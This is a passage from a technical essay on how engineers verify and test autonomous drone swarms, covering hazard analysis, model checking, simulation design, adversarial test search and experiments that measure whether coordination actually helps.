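The usual control diagram places controllers above the things they control, which does not suit swarms well because the drones are equals. Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extended STPA to controllers that work as a team. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied another extension, for coordination, to a Norwegian military programme in which operators manage up to three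 drones. The operators switched between two roles and sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a remark from a colleague. Alerts overloaded them when several drones were flying, and they were unsure which sensor the system would prioritise. The researchers already had observers' notes and voice logs from the training course, so their study is better evidence that STPA can organise known problems than that it can predict new ones.

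Analysts who get stuck on the fourth step can use the prompts in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025). For each message from machine to person, the analyst asks whether it is accurate, whether it changes sharply when the input hardly changes, and whether the person can understand it in time. In the paper's invented air-traffic example, software recommends a landing order that the controller cannot understand. The controller may then start to ignore the software, or accept its advice anyway. The search operator could react to a stream of sightings in either way.

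### Checking every state of a swarm

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a precisely stated property, or to show that it does not. In one common form, model checking, engineers build a finite model of the design and software checks every state the model can reach. A state is a complete snapshot of the system, including the position, heading and mode of every robot. If the property fails, the software can show engineers the sequence of states that leads to the failure.

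*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) examines Alpha, a set of swarm rules meant to keep robots within radio range of one another. Each robot normally goes straight ahead. If it loses contact with another robot and has too few neighbours left, it turns back. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction. The paper checks whether all the robots would eventually be connected.

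One of their models has three robots on a grid of 8 × 8 cells that wraps around at the edges. Each robot can be in any of 64 cells, face four ways and be in one of two modes of motion, which gives 512 possible states. The robots move in turn, so the model also has to record whose turn it is. The total is

512 × 512 × 512 × 3 = 402,653,184 states.

The total grows so fast because any state of one robot can be combined with any state of the others. Enlarging the grid to 9 × 9 cells only doubles the total. Adding a fourth robot to the original grid multiplies it by 683, to about 275 billion, and 20 robots would have about 3 × 10⁵⁵ states. The rules make many of these states unreachable (the three robots can reach only about 1.1 million), but the reachable states multiply too. Computer scientists call this state-space explosion. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) attributes it to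 the many robots acting at once and to their changing surroundings.

Antuña and colleagues used symmetry to reduce the problem. Three robots in a given formation are in essentially the same situation wherever the formation is on the grid and whichever way it faces, so the researchers described the positions of two robots relative to the third. On a 6 × 6 grid, this cut the time for a check from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The largest grid they could check for three robots grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16, but a full check of four robots on the 6 × 6 grid did not finish within their limit of five days. They used a PC with four gigabytes of memory, and a modern machine would do better. But each extra robot multiplies the number of states several hundred times, so a computer a thousand times as powerful might allow only one more robot.

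Their results also show the risk of relying on very small examples. The property held for three robots on grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 cells, but failed at 5 × 5, where one robot could leave the others and never regain contact. This does not contradict the small scope hypothesis, since 5 × 5 is still small, but an engineer who had stopped at 4 × 4 would have missed the fault despite three successful proofs.

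The failure occurs only if the robots' random choices keep falling into the same unhelpful pattern forever, which is possible in the model but may be very unlikely in practice. The researchers also built a second model of Alpha, with explicit collision avoidance, and got different results from those of the earlier model. They left open whether either model was wrong.

Other published checks are of a similar size. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes earlier work that modelled each robot's controller almost as implemented and found checking feasible for fewer than four robots. The military example in *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) has three ground-controlled drones attacking one target.

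### Checking a swarm of any size

If the drones are identical, it often does not matter which drone is doing what. Suppose each of the 20 search drones is in one of five modes: searching, checking a sighting, giving way, returning or landed. Recording the mode of each drone gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Recording only how many drones are in each mode gives 10,626. Recording only which modes have at least one drone gives 31, and that number stays the same however many drones are added.

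*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) describes a model that follows a few robots individually and summarises the rest by the set of states they occupy between them. To check that no more than four drones in a swarm of twenty ever look at one sighting, engineers could follow five drones individually and summarise the other fifteen. With five modes per drone, that gives at most 5⁵ × 31 = 96,875 combinations of modes, before the engineers add positions and surroundings. If the property holds in this model, it also holds for every larger swarm.

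If the property fails in the summary model, however, the result is inconclusive, because the summary allows some behaviour that no real swarm could produce. The method also assumes that the robots are identical and fairly simple. A drone with a damaged camera no longer behaves like the others, so engineers would have to add that fault to the model.

Many swarms also use chance in their rules, as Alpha does when a robot turns at random. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano show that verifying such swarms when their size is unknown is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Their procedure gives answers in some cases, and they tried it on examples including foraging robots and a jammed radio channel.

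Engineers can also estimate the probabilities from data. Abeywickrama and colleagues did this for their cloakroom robots by simulating them and recording how many were in each state at each time step. This keeps the model small, but the model will omit any situation that never arose in the simulation.

A proof about a model may not carry over to real drones, and researchers seldom find out whether it does. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 papers on new methods for controlling, verifying or managing swarms. Only 8% included outdoor experiments, and only 1% involved more than three drones outdoors. When the same researchers put a published collision check on eight real drones, the original code was too slow, even after they greatly simplified the algorithm.

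### Why verified systems still misbehave

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, Rushby asks how a system can fail after engineers have verified its parts and its design. Rushby suspects that talk of emergence here is "more glitter than substance", and attributes the failures to ignorance. Engineers may not know all the requirements that will turn out to matter, all the behaviours of each component, or all the interactions among components.

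The first kind of ignorance arises because some requirements make sense only for the whole system. "Collision", for example, can't be defined for a car's brakes or steering alone. Similarly, nothing in one drone's software corresponds to "a neglected corner". The engineers could have checked for neglected corners if they had thought of it.

Rushby uses three components to illustrate ignorance of behaviours and interactions. Engineers prove that A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q. When all three run together, P fails because something C does affects how A and B interact. Suppose engineers have proved that drones A and B search neighbouring strips without leaving a gap, and that A and C exchange messages correctly. Then a faulty battery sensor makes C report that it is returning home when it is not. A moves over to cover C's area and leaves a gap next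 to B, even though A and B have followed their rules and A and C have exchanged messages correctly.

On this view, the remedy is to find out more. Rushby sees hazard analysis as a systematic attempt to think of everything, and would like software to do more of it. But he accepts that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself. Analysis relies on simplified descriptions, so for these systems the lists of requirements, behaviours and interactions will always be incomplete. He expects widespread emergent misbehaviour to be inevitable, and recommends trying to prevent it while also building systems that can detect and adapt to it.

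Even complete lists would not be enough, because someone would still have to work out the consequences. The search drones' rules all fit on one page, yet a careful reader could easily miss that they lead the drones to crowd around the rock. "Ignorance" covers this case only if it includes not having worked out what known rules imply.

### Cost and coverage

Monterey Phoenix is probably the cheapest method to start with. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Intuitive NPS-Developed Behavior Analysis Tool Now Accessible to the Public* describes the tool as free and open source, and Giammarco reports that students from high school upwards have found unspecified behaviour with it. Most of the cost is the time people spend reading histories. STPA needs time from people who know the method and people who know the system, and the Department of Defense's warning about quality suggests that it would be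 a mistake to save money on either. The department says formal verification has a high initial cost because it needs specialists and specialised tools. It may also be unsuitable where a system interacts with the physical world in complicated ways, as a swarm in gusty hill country does.

The methods also differ in which problems they would catch, and the following table compares them on four problems from the drone example. The entries are judgements based on how the methods work, and a skilled analyst might catch more problems than the table suggests.

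| Problem | Monterey Phoenix | STPA | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone low on fuel tracks a new target | Appears among the histories at scope 2 | Likely to come up when analysts ask when tracking would be unsafe | Found if somebody has written a rule about fuel |
| Three drones hover while giving way to one another | Found with three drones, if the model includes waiting | Likely to come up under "lasts too long" | Found easily, since three drones are enough |
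| Half the swarm circles a warm rock | Shows repeated sightings of one rock, but not the neglected ground | Identified as possible, with no estimate of size | Too many drones to check individually; a summary model might work |
| Drones search a valley twice | Found if the model includes lost messages | Likely, because analysts ask what happens when information does not arrive | Found if the model includes lost messages and a rule against double searching |

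Model checking gives the strongest guarantee because it covers every state of the model, but it checks only the properties that engineers specify. STPA covers the widest range of causes, including tired operators and confusing displays, but gives the weakest guarantee. Monterey Phoenix is exhaustive within its scope and does not require engineers to specify properties in advance, which makes it useful for finding requirements that nobody has written.

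A programme could therefore begin with STPA, while the design is still a sketch, and use the resulting scenarios to decide which events to model in Monterey Phoenix. The resulting requirements, such as what a drone must do when it is low on fuel, can become properties for a model checker. Developers would still need to simulate the swarm to estimate how many drones crowd around the rock, how long they stay and how much ground goes unsearched.

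## Choosing which simulations to run

A simulator can fly the search swarm thousands of times before anyone buys a drone, but it cannot cover every situation. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly forces and enemy action. If the simulator ran a hundred times faster than real time, a 45-minute search would take 27 seconds. With 10,000 processors, a billion searches would take about a month and a trillion about 86 years.

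Testers therefore must pick a few runs to represent the rest. Test coverage is how much of the operating envelope those runs represent. Repeating one set of conditions adds little coverage, because it only shows how much the results vary under those conditions. Test coverage differs from "code coverage", the share of a program's code that a test executes. A test can execute every line of the drones' software without ever bringing two drones to the same rock.

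Testers choose simulations in three main ways. In a designed experiment, they spread a few runs evenly over the envelope to learn which conditions matter. In combinatorial testing, they make sure every pair or triple of settings occurs in some run. In adversarial search, software uses the results of earlier runs to construct new ones in which the system behaves worse.

### Designed experiments

Suppose testers want to know how wind, message delay and the number of warm rocks affect search time. If each factor has a low and a high setting, there are eight combinations, but four runs are enough for a first estimate of each factor's effect.

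| Run | Wind | Message delay | Warm rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Low | High | High |
| 3 | High | Low | High |
| 4 | High | High | Low |

This is an orthogonal array, a set of runs in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears equally often. To estimate the effect of wind, testers subtract the average time of runs 1 and 2 from the average time of runs 3 and 4. Each average includes both settings of delay and both settings of warm rocks, so the separate effects of those factors cancel out.

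The joint effect of two factors does not cancel out. If slow messages and many rocks together make the drones crowd, the search will be slow only in run 2, and low wind will appear to be the cause. Designed experiments therefore work best as a first scan, when most factors act more or less separately and testers can follow up odd results.

Defence manufacturers have a practical reason to want such a scan. Kjeldaas, Haugen and Syverud (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detecting Emergent Behavior in System Testing* that military systems stay in service for a long time and their subsystems keep changing. Manufacturers have to check that each change does no harm, but they find it hard to write acceptance criteria for behaviour that comes from interactions between subsystems, and they often discover such behaviour late.

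*A Procedure for Exploring Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior* (Haugen, Muller and Kokkula, 2024) proposes a way for the Norwegian defence and maritime company KONGSBERG to choose simulations. Engineers first define what counts as success. They scan the envelope coarsely with an orthogonal array, estimate each factor's effect by regression (fitting a simple equation to the results), and then run a finer scan wherever the results look bad. An earlier study at the company found designed experiments 5 to 50 times as effective as the company's existing test strategy, although the engineers already expected the unwanted behaviour in that study. People still have to choose the factors, and leaving out an important one can make the exercise useless.

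Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, tried the approach on a simulated autonomous vessel searching for a ship in distress. A run passed if the vessel detected the ship. Because there was only one autonomous vessel, the study covers interactions with the sea, the weather and the other ship, but not interactions within a swarm.

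The first scan tested 12 factors at two settings each, using 16 of the 4,096 possible combinations. Only six of the factors affected whether the vessel detected the ship. After discussing the results with the company's experts, the researchers kept wind speed, wave height, visibility and the ship's position, heading and speed for the next stage, and compared two camera resolutions.

In the second scan, each of those six conditions had five settings, giving 15,625 possible combinations. The researchers ran 25 of them for each camera resolution. The vessel missed the ship in one run with the low-resolution camera and in seven with the high-resolution camera. The researchers then looked more closely around a suspicious point for the high-resolution camera, where six of eight runs failed. For comparison, they also ran all 64 combinations there, and 40 failed.

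The whole study took 259 runs, whereas testing every combination at every stage would have taken 52,315. Haugen and colleagues add that changing one factor at a time from the default settings would have found none of the failures. But the 64-run comparison revealed effects involving three or more factors, which they had assumed would not matter. They recommend the method when resources are limited and the system is not safety-critical.

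The regression explained 93% of the variation in the first 16 runs, which the paper takes as a sign that the regression's estimates are trustworthy. That figure deserves caution, because an equation with 12 effects fitted to 16 runs would explain about 80% of the variation in purely random results on average.

The other figure concerns the low-resolution camera. One close-up run failed unexpectedly, and further runs failed only within about 0.1% of each factor's range around that point. The estimated probability of failure in the surrounding area was 0.8% to 1.6%, which matches the width of this pocket of failures along one factor. But six factors varied, so a box-shaped pocket would fill less than one part in 50 billion of the area. Eight runs would almost never hit a pocket that small by chance, so there may be many such pockets, or the simulator may have a quirk at those settings.

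### Covering every pair of settings

Some failures occur only under a particular combination of settings and barely change average results. Combinatorial testing is a good way to find these failures, especially when factors have distinct settings and each run either passes or fails.

Suppose the testers choose ten factors for the search swarm, including wind, message delay, position error and the number of warm rocks, and give each a low, a medium and a high setting. Running every combination would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. An orthogonal array needs only 27. Any two factors have nine combinations of settings, and each of the nine appears in three runs. (If testers need each pair only once, without the balance that helps them estimate effects, 15 runs will do.)

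Suppose half the swarm circles a rock only when three conditions coincide: there are many warm rocks, position errors are large enough to make one rock look like several, and messages are so slow that drones set off before they learn that others are already there.

The usual way to build a 27-run array is to list all 27 combinations of three basic factors and calculate the other settings from them. Number the settings 0, 1 and 2. If warm rocks and position error are basic factors, the setting for message delay might be their sum, minus 3 if the sum is 3 or more. The array then contains these delays:

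| | Low position error | Medium position error | High position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few warm rocks** | Low delay | Medium delay | High delay |
| **Some warm rocks** | Medium delay | High delay | Low delay |
| **Many warm rocks** | High delay | Low delay | Medium delay |

Every pair of high settings occurs somewhere in the table, but the runs with many rocks and high position error all have a medium delay. The testers would therefore never produce the crowding, however many times they repeated the 27 runs.

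Ten factors form 120 groups of three. Even with the best choice of columns, the standard 27-run array fully covers only 99 of them. It omits 18 of the 27 combinations in each of the other 21 groups, so it misses 378 of the 3,240 three-way combinations, or about 12%. Testers who already suspect three particular factors can make them the basic factors, which guarantees that all 27 of their combinations occur.

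For ten factors with three settings each, an 81-run array covers every combination of settings for any three factors, but it can miss a behaviour that needs four conditions. Random runs are a useful supplement. Each has a one in 27 chance of setting three particular factors to high, so 27 random runs would include that combination 64% of the time, and 81 would include it 95% of the time.

These figures are for how often the conditions occur, not how often the drones crowd. The 81-run array has three runs with all three conditions. If the drones crowd in only a tenth of such runs, the array would miss the crowding 73% of the time. Testers should therefore repeat each run with different random numbers, and they need many more runs to measure how rare a behaviour is.

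### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial search suits testers who can describe a bad outcome but do not know what causes it. Kidney and Denzinger's *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* uses an evolutionary algorithm for this search. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate tests, combines and alters the better ones, and discards the worst.

They tested two agents that students had written for ARES 2, a teaching simulator in which agents dig earthquake survivors out of rubble. Some pieces of rubble need several agents digging at once, and agents from different teams can help one another. The researchers added two attackers of their own to hinder the students' agents over 50 rounds. The search worked as follows:

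1. The software creates seven candidates at random. Each candidate is a list of actions for each attacker, one action per round.
2. It runs the simulation with each candidate and adds up the students' running score over all the rounds. A low total is good for the attackers.
3. To choose a parent for a new candidate, it draws three candidates at random and takes the best of them.
4. It makes new candidates by joining the start of one parent's lists to the end of another's, or by changing the actions in one round. Sometimes it aims the change at the moment just before the students' team scored.
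5. It replaces the worst candidates with the new ones, and repeats the process for ten generations.

A search took about five hours. The researchers also reversed the goal, to evolve partners that helped the students' agents. The table gives the points the students' team scored in three purpose-built worlds and three random ones. For two copies of the team, it gives the better copy's score.

| World | Team alone | Two copies of the team | With evolved helpers | With evolved attackers |
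|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Special 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Special 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

The recordings were more informative than the scores. In the first and third special worlds, whenever an attacker came near, the students' agents stopped digging for survivors they could have rescued alone. Eventually they did nothing, although they had energy and time left. In the other worlds, they detected that no help was coming and carried on alone. The attackers were far simpler than the agents they defeated, since they only had to follow a fixed list of actions. Kidney and Denzinger report no comparison with random attackers given the same number of runs, so it is unclear how much evolving the attackers helped.

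An attacker doesn't have to be another agent. Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2009), in *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, evolved lists of delivery jobs and the times at which a group of self-organising delivery agents learned of them. They scored each list by

(cost of the group's solution − cost of the best solution) ÷ cost of the best solution,

using a very good solution where they could not find the best. The search found lists that the group handled around 3.5 times worse than a very good solution. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the comparison solution uses knowledge of jobs that the agents have not yet received.

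For the search swarm, a candidate could be a list of events, such as "a warm rock appears here at minute 12" or "drone 7 loses its radio at minute 20". The score could be the size of the largest unsearched patch after 45 minutes. Testers would have to limit the events to plausible ones, or the search for failures will produce unrealistic cases, such as 200 rocks and 20 broken radios. Even a plausible result shows only that a failure can happen, not how often it will.

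Recent work tries to make the search more efficient by using knowledge of how the agents affect one another. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes software that looks for ways to falsify one drone's GPS position so that the swarm's reactions cause a collision. One version uses a graph of the drones' influence on one another to pick promising pairs of drones. The graph raised its success rate more than tenfold, to an average of 48.8%. Another version averaged 60.2% against one swarm control algorithm and 86.5% against a second. Both versions succeeded more often with larger swarms, so a search with only a few drones could understate the danger.

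*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method for choosing tests of agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each agent estimates how much reward the group can still earn. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, they may be about to choose conflicting actions. DisQ compares the estimates at the start of a possible test and runs the test only if they differ by more than a set amount. In most of the configurations the researchers tried, across four simulated environments, DisQ found more failures than random or evolutionary search without this filter.

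DisQ needs access to the agents' internal estimates, and it misses disagreements that arise later in a run. Gross and colleagues also define failure relative to the agents' usual performance, for example as a reward more than two standard deviations below their average. A swarm that always searches badly could therefore have few failures by this definition.

The results of a search also depend on its oracle, the rule that decides which runs count as failures. *FairTest* (2026) notes that earlier methods for testing groups of learning agents look for functional failures or lost robustness. It searches instead for runs in which the agents share rewards unfairly. It builds on MASTest, which favours varied runs and returns to situations that have led to errors before. *FLARE* (2026) applies a coverage-guided search to groups of language-model agents.

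### Edges, outliers and false alarms

Once testers have some results, software can help them choose which conditions to simulate next. The Department of Defense recommends automated boundary testing, which looks for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the result. Suppose the swarm searches 96% of the area with a message delay of two seconds but only 70% with a delay of three. Testing the midpoint and repeating in whichever half contains the drop narrows the range from one second to about 0.03 seconds in five steps. Each step needs several runs, because chance also affects the swarm's results. A delay near the drop is a good choice for a live flight, since a small error in the simulator would matter most there.

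The department pairs this with automated outlier search, in which software flags results far from the average, commonly those more than three standard deviations away. If the results follow a normal distribution, this rule flags 0.27% of ordinary values, so 20 measurements from each of 10,000 runs would produce about 540 false alarms. If the drones crowded in ten runs and each of those runs produced one real alarm, fewer than 2% of all alarms would be real.

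A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but may miss some of the ten. Testers can instead use software to group similar alarms and have a person review one or two recordings from each group. They can also compare new alarms with recordings that reviewers have already judged, as long as someone still reviews familiar patterns that appear in new conditions.

Outlier search can also miss a fault because the fault is common. Suppose the swarm searches 97% of the area in 60% of runs, but crowds together and searches only 80% of the area in the rest. The average is about 90% and the standard deviation about 8 percentage points, so the bad runs are only 1.2 standard deviations below average and the search does not flag them. A fixed limit from the requirements, such as the swarm's 95% coverage, would catch all of them. A plot of the results would also show two separate clusters.

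### What a simulator can hide or invent

All these methods find behaviour in the simulator, and repeating a simulated run cannot show that real drones would behave the same way. Group behaviour is especially sensitive to details of timing and communication that hardly matter for one drone.

Message delay is one such detail. If simulated messages arrive instantly, each drone is told at once that others are on their way to a warm rock, and it stays where it is. With a delay of several seconds, half a dozen drones may set off before the first message arrives, and a simulator that leaves out the delay would not show this crowding.

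A simulation with the right average rate of radio loss can still mislead testers if the timing of the losses is wrong. If a simulator drops 10% of messages at random, the chance that a drone loses any given five in a row is 1 in 100,000. A real drone in a deep valley may lose every message for several minutes and none for the rest of the flight, which could also average 10%. Only the long outage would make drones search the valley twice.

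Synchronised timing in a simulation can produce unrealistic behaviour. If all the simulated drones start together, fly at exactly the same speed and make decisions at the same instant, three of them will often reach a crossing point at the same moment and hover while giving way to one another. Small differences between real drones would make such ties rarer. Some simulators instead update the drones one after another in a fixed order. Each drone then knows what the previous one chose, so two drones never claim the same ground at the same moment, though real drones might.

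Testers can check for some of these effects without flying. They can shift each drone's clock by a random fraction of a second, shuffle the update order, and replace random message loss with loss recorded from real radios. If a behaviour disappears after a tiny shift in the clocks, it may be an artefact, although a live test is a better way to tell.

Running a simulation faster than real time can also make its results less realistic. The Department of Defense recommends running the system's actual software in the simulator when practical, but warns that some of this software works properly only in real time. Testers can check for this problem by running the software at normal speed on the type of processor the drone uses, to see whether it still makes its decisions in time.

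The main check is to compare the simulator with live data. The department advises testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average. For example, a simulator might send three drones to every warm rock, while in five live searches the numbers are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11. Both average three, but crowding occurs only in the live searches. When accurate tests disagree with large batches of simpler simulations, the simpler model is usually at fault. Testers should then repair it and rerun the affected batches.

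If a simulator's results agree with live flights, that supports the simulator only in conditions like those of the flights. A test with five real drones can confirm the message delays and position errors that the simulator uses, but it cannot confirm that ten out of twenty drones would circle a rock. Testers can fly larger and larger groups, or combine a few real drones with simulated ones in live, virtual and constructive testing. They should write down the simulator's prediction before each flight, because it is easy to adjust a model afterwards until it matches.

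## Confirming that the intended group effect works

Testers need to separate the effect of the search drones' interaction from the effect of their number. Twenty drones will search a lot of ground even if they ignore one another, so good coverage in the simulator does not prove that they benefit from working together.

A large number of drones can achieve a great deal without working as a group. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence institute, reports that Ukraine used 117 partly autonomous drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian bombers. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that operators steered the drones remotely and that on-board software took over if the signal failed. Ukraine's security service claimed that the drones hit 41 aircraft, and even conservative counts include at least a dozen destroyed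 bombers. Drones controlled this way don't need to respond to one another, so the attack's success is not evidence of a group effect.

*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017) lists three advantages of swarms over single robots: they can do parts of a task in parallel, act in several places at once, and carry on when one robot fails. But twenty drones with separate search areas can do all of this without exchanging messages. Testers therefore have to show that coordination adds something beyond these advantages before they credit it for the swarm's performance.

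### Working together and working apart

The basic test compares the swarm with the same twenty drones working separately, with the same cameras, batteries, hills and launch times. When working separately, the drones don't share which ground they have searched or what they have detected. They still give way to one another to avoid crashes, so that the test measures only the benefit of sharing information.

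Simply switching off the messages would make the comparison too easy for the swarm. Without reports of which ground is already searched, twenty drones from one launch site would all start on the same hillside and follow much the same route. Almost any coordination would beat that. Testers can use two fairer comparisons:

- **Independent search.** Each drone starts at a random place and searches without regard to the others.
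- **Fixed strips.** Before take-off, a planner divides the area into twenty equal strips and gives one to each drone.

Suppose one drone can search 1.5 square kilometres in 45 minutes, ignoring the flight out from the launch site. Twenty drones could then search 30 square kilometres, which is half as much again as the 20 they have to cover. In an independent search, each drone covers 7.5% of the area, so the expected share that n drones cover between them is

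C(n) = 1 − (1 − 0.075)ⁿ.

Twenty drones working independently would reach 79%, because they often search the same ground. Reaching the required 95% would take 39 independent drones. If the swarm reaches 95% with twenty, its coordination has the same effect as adding about 19 independent drones.

The fixed strips are harder to beat. Each drone needs only 30 minutes to search its one square kilometre, so together the drones cover the whole area with 15 minutes to spare. A swarm cannot improve on complete coverage, so if nothing goes wrong, the programme could do without one.

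The swarm's advantage appears when drones fail. The table gives the expected share of the area searched in 45 minutes if some drones fail at launch. The last column is an upper limit that assumes the remaining drones divide the ground perfectly.

| Drones still flying | Independent search | Fixed strips | Perfect sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 15 | 69% | 75% | 100% |
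| 10 | 54% | 50% | 75% |

The swarm's requirement allows for the loss of two drones. With fixed strips, even one failure at launch leaves a square kilometre unsearched, ten times the largest patch the requirement permits. With ten drones left, fixed strips do worse than independent search, because each drone stops when it finishes its own strip.

Testers can therefore define the benefit of interaction as

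B = coverage by the swarm − coverage by the best non-interacting plan,

with the same drones and the same failures on both sides. In the ideal case, B is zero when all twenty drones work, 10 percentage points when two fail and 25 points when five fail. For this swarm, the intended effect that needs confirming is that drones take over ground their neighbours have left.

Messages might also affect a swarm's performance for reasons unrelated to their content, such as the processing time they take up. To check this in simulation, testers can keep the radio traffic the same but replace the contents of each message with those of a message from another run. If the swarm performs just as well, the information in the original messages was not helping it.

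### Why the comparison takes 82 runs in each arm

Suppose a search succeeds if it meets both coverage limits, and drones break down at random times. The swarm succeeds in 80% of searches, while the fixed strips succeed in 60%. Testers do not know these rates and have to estimate them from a limited number of runs, or searches. The number they need in each arm of the comparison is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

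where p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.7. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, counting errors in either direction. The 0.84 gives the testers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these values,

n = (1.270 + 0.531)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 81.1,

which rounds up to 82 runs in each arm, or 164 in all. A simulator that runs a hundred times faster than real time would finish them in about an hour and a quarter on one processor. On a range, the same comparison would take 3,280 drone flights.

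Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. To tell an 80% success rate from a 70% one, testers would need 294 runs in each arm. They also need to vary the hills, wind and breakdowns from run to run.

Testers can reduce the number of runs needed in two ways. They can give both groups the same hills, weather and breakdowns in each pair of runs, so that an unusually difficult hillside affects both. They can also compare the percentage of ground searched, because a pass-or-fail result discards the difference between 94% and 40% coverage. If average coverage differs between the groups by one standard deviation, about 17 runs with each group are enough.

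Outperforming separate drones shows that the interaction helps, but the programme team also needs to know whether the swarm is good enough for the mission. A swarm that succeeds 80% of the time would still fall short of a 90% requirement.

### Varying group size

The next step is to repeat the comparison with groups of different sizes, such as 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 drones. According to earlier work by Lerman and Galstyan, cited in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), a swarm's total performance rises as it grows, but each vehicle contributes less. Beyond some size, the vehicles interfere with one another so much that adding more lowers the total.

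If the search area stays at 20 square kilometres, the benefit of extra drones will level off even in an ideal swarm, because there will be no ground left to search. Testers should therefore also run trials with one square kilometre per drone. An ideal swarm would then cover the same share of its area at every size, and any decline would point to interference, longer journeys or slower messages.

Brown and Adams found that a poor measure of a group effect can easily mislead testers. They studied congestion for a team in OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, developed large swarms for infantry fighting in towns. Before the final exercise, they ran 800 simulations of aircraft leaving a small launch zone at Fort Campbell, varying the spacing, layout and number of launch waves. A blockage occurred when an aircraft could not find a clear path and had to hover while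 it replanned.

The tightest spacing, two metres, produced the fewest blockages but some of the longest total delays. Individual blockages lasted longer, and fewer aircraft got beyond the launch zone. Someone who counted only blockages would have picked one of the worst arrangements. Brown and Adams concluded that total time blocked was the more reliable measure.

Three launch waves led to less total blocked time than either one or six, so comparing only the smallest and largest numbers would have missed the best choice. The same could happen with group size, which is a good reason to test several sizes in between.

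### Taking away drones and messages

Testers can then remove drones during the search, for example two at random, two neighbours, or the two that pass on the most messages. Coverage falls a little with each loss in a robust swarm, but in a fragile one it may hold steady for several losses and then collapse.

Limited radio range is a likely cause of a collapse. Twenty drones spread evenly over 20 square kilometres are about 1 kilometre apart, while ten are about 1.4 kilometres apart. If hills limit the radios to 1.2 kilometres, neighbouring drones start to lose contact once fewer than 14 remain. Each further loss then removes a camera and also reduces the flow of information between the remaining drones.

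Testers can separate these effects in a simulator. In one set of runs, they remove ten drones but let the others exchange messages at any distance, so any drop in coverage comes from having fewer searchers. In another, all twenty drones keep flying while the testers block an increasing share of the messages, up to 100%, so any drop comes from losing information.

If coverage barely changes when the drones exchange no messages, the messages are not producing the spread, and the terrain or the launch order may be. Coverage might even improve. On a slope with many warm rocks, a drone that never receives its neighbours' false sightings keeps searching, so losing some messages could reduce crowding. A tester who sees coverage rise as communications get worse has probably found an unwanted interaction as well as the intended one.

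### From surrogates to mixed flights

Before flying the real drones, a programme can run their software on surrogates, vehicles that stand in for them, to find problems while a crash costs less. The Department of Defense says in its autonomy guidebook that a surrogate can be as simple as a foam hobby aircraft. It describes a possible progression from simulated flight to a small unmanned aircraft, then to a specially equipped fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the intended platform.

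When surrogates stand in for a group, they must preserve the timing of interactions between members as well as the software. Suppose the search drones fly at 20 metres a second and the surrogates at 10. During a three-second message delay, a search drone travels 60 metres but a surrogate only 30, so with the same spacing the surrogates have more time to react to their neighbours. Testers could lengthen the delay to six seconds to compensate, but this would not reproduce differences in turning, braking or battery life.

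The department also warns that tests with simplified, small-scale vehicles can miss critical interactions in the complete system. For example, five surrogates might share search areas perfectly in a test that doesn't reveal the radio congestion among twenty drones, so the programme would still need separate checks at full size.

Live, virtual and constructive testing lets testers enlarge the group without buying more aircraft. "Live" refers to real vehicles, "virtual" to people operating simulators, and "constructive" to entities that software simulates completely. The department advises programmes to start mostly with constructive entities and gradually add people and real vehicles as the system matures.

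Testers could, for instance, combine five real search drones with fifteen simulated ones. Of the 190 possible pairs in this group, 10 contain two real drones, 75 contain one real and one simulated drone, and 105 contain two simulated drones. Testers can use the mixed pairs to check how the real drones' software responds to messages. Only the 10 real pairs, about 5% of the total, can show what happens when one drone flies through another's downdraught or their radios interfere.

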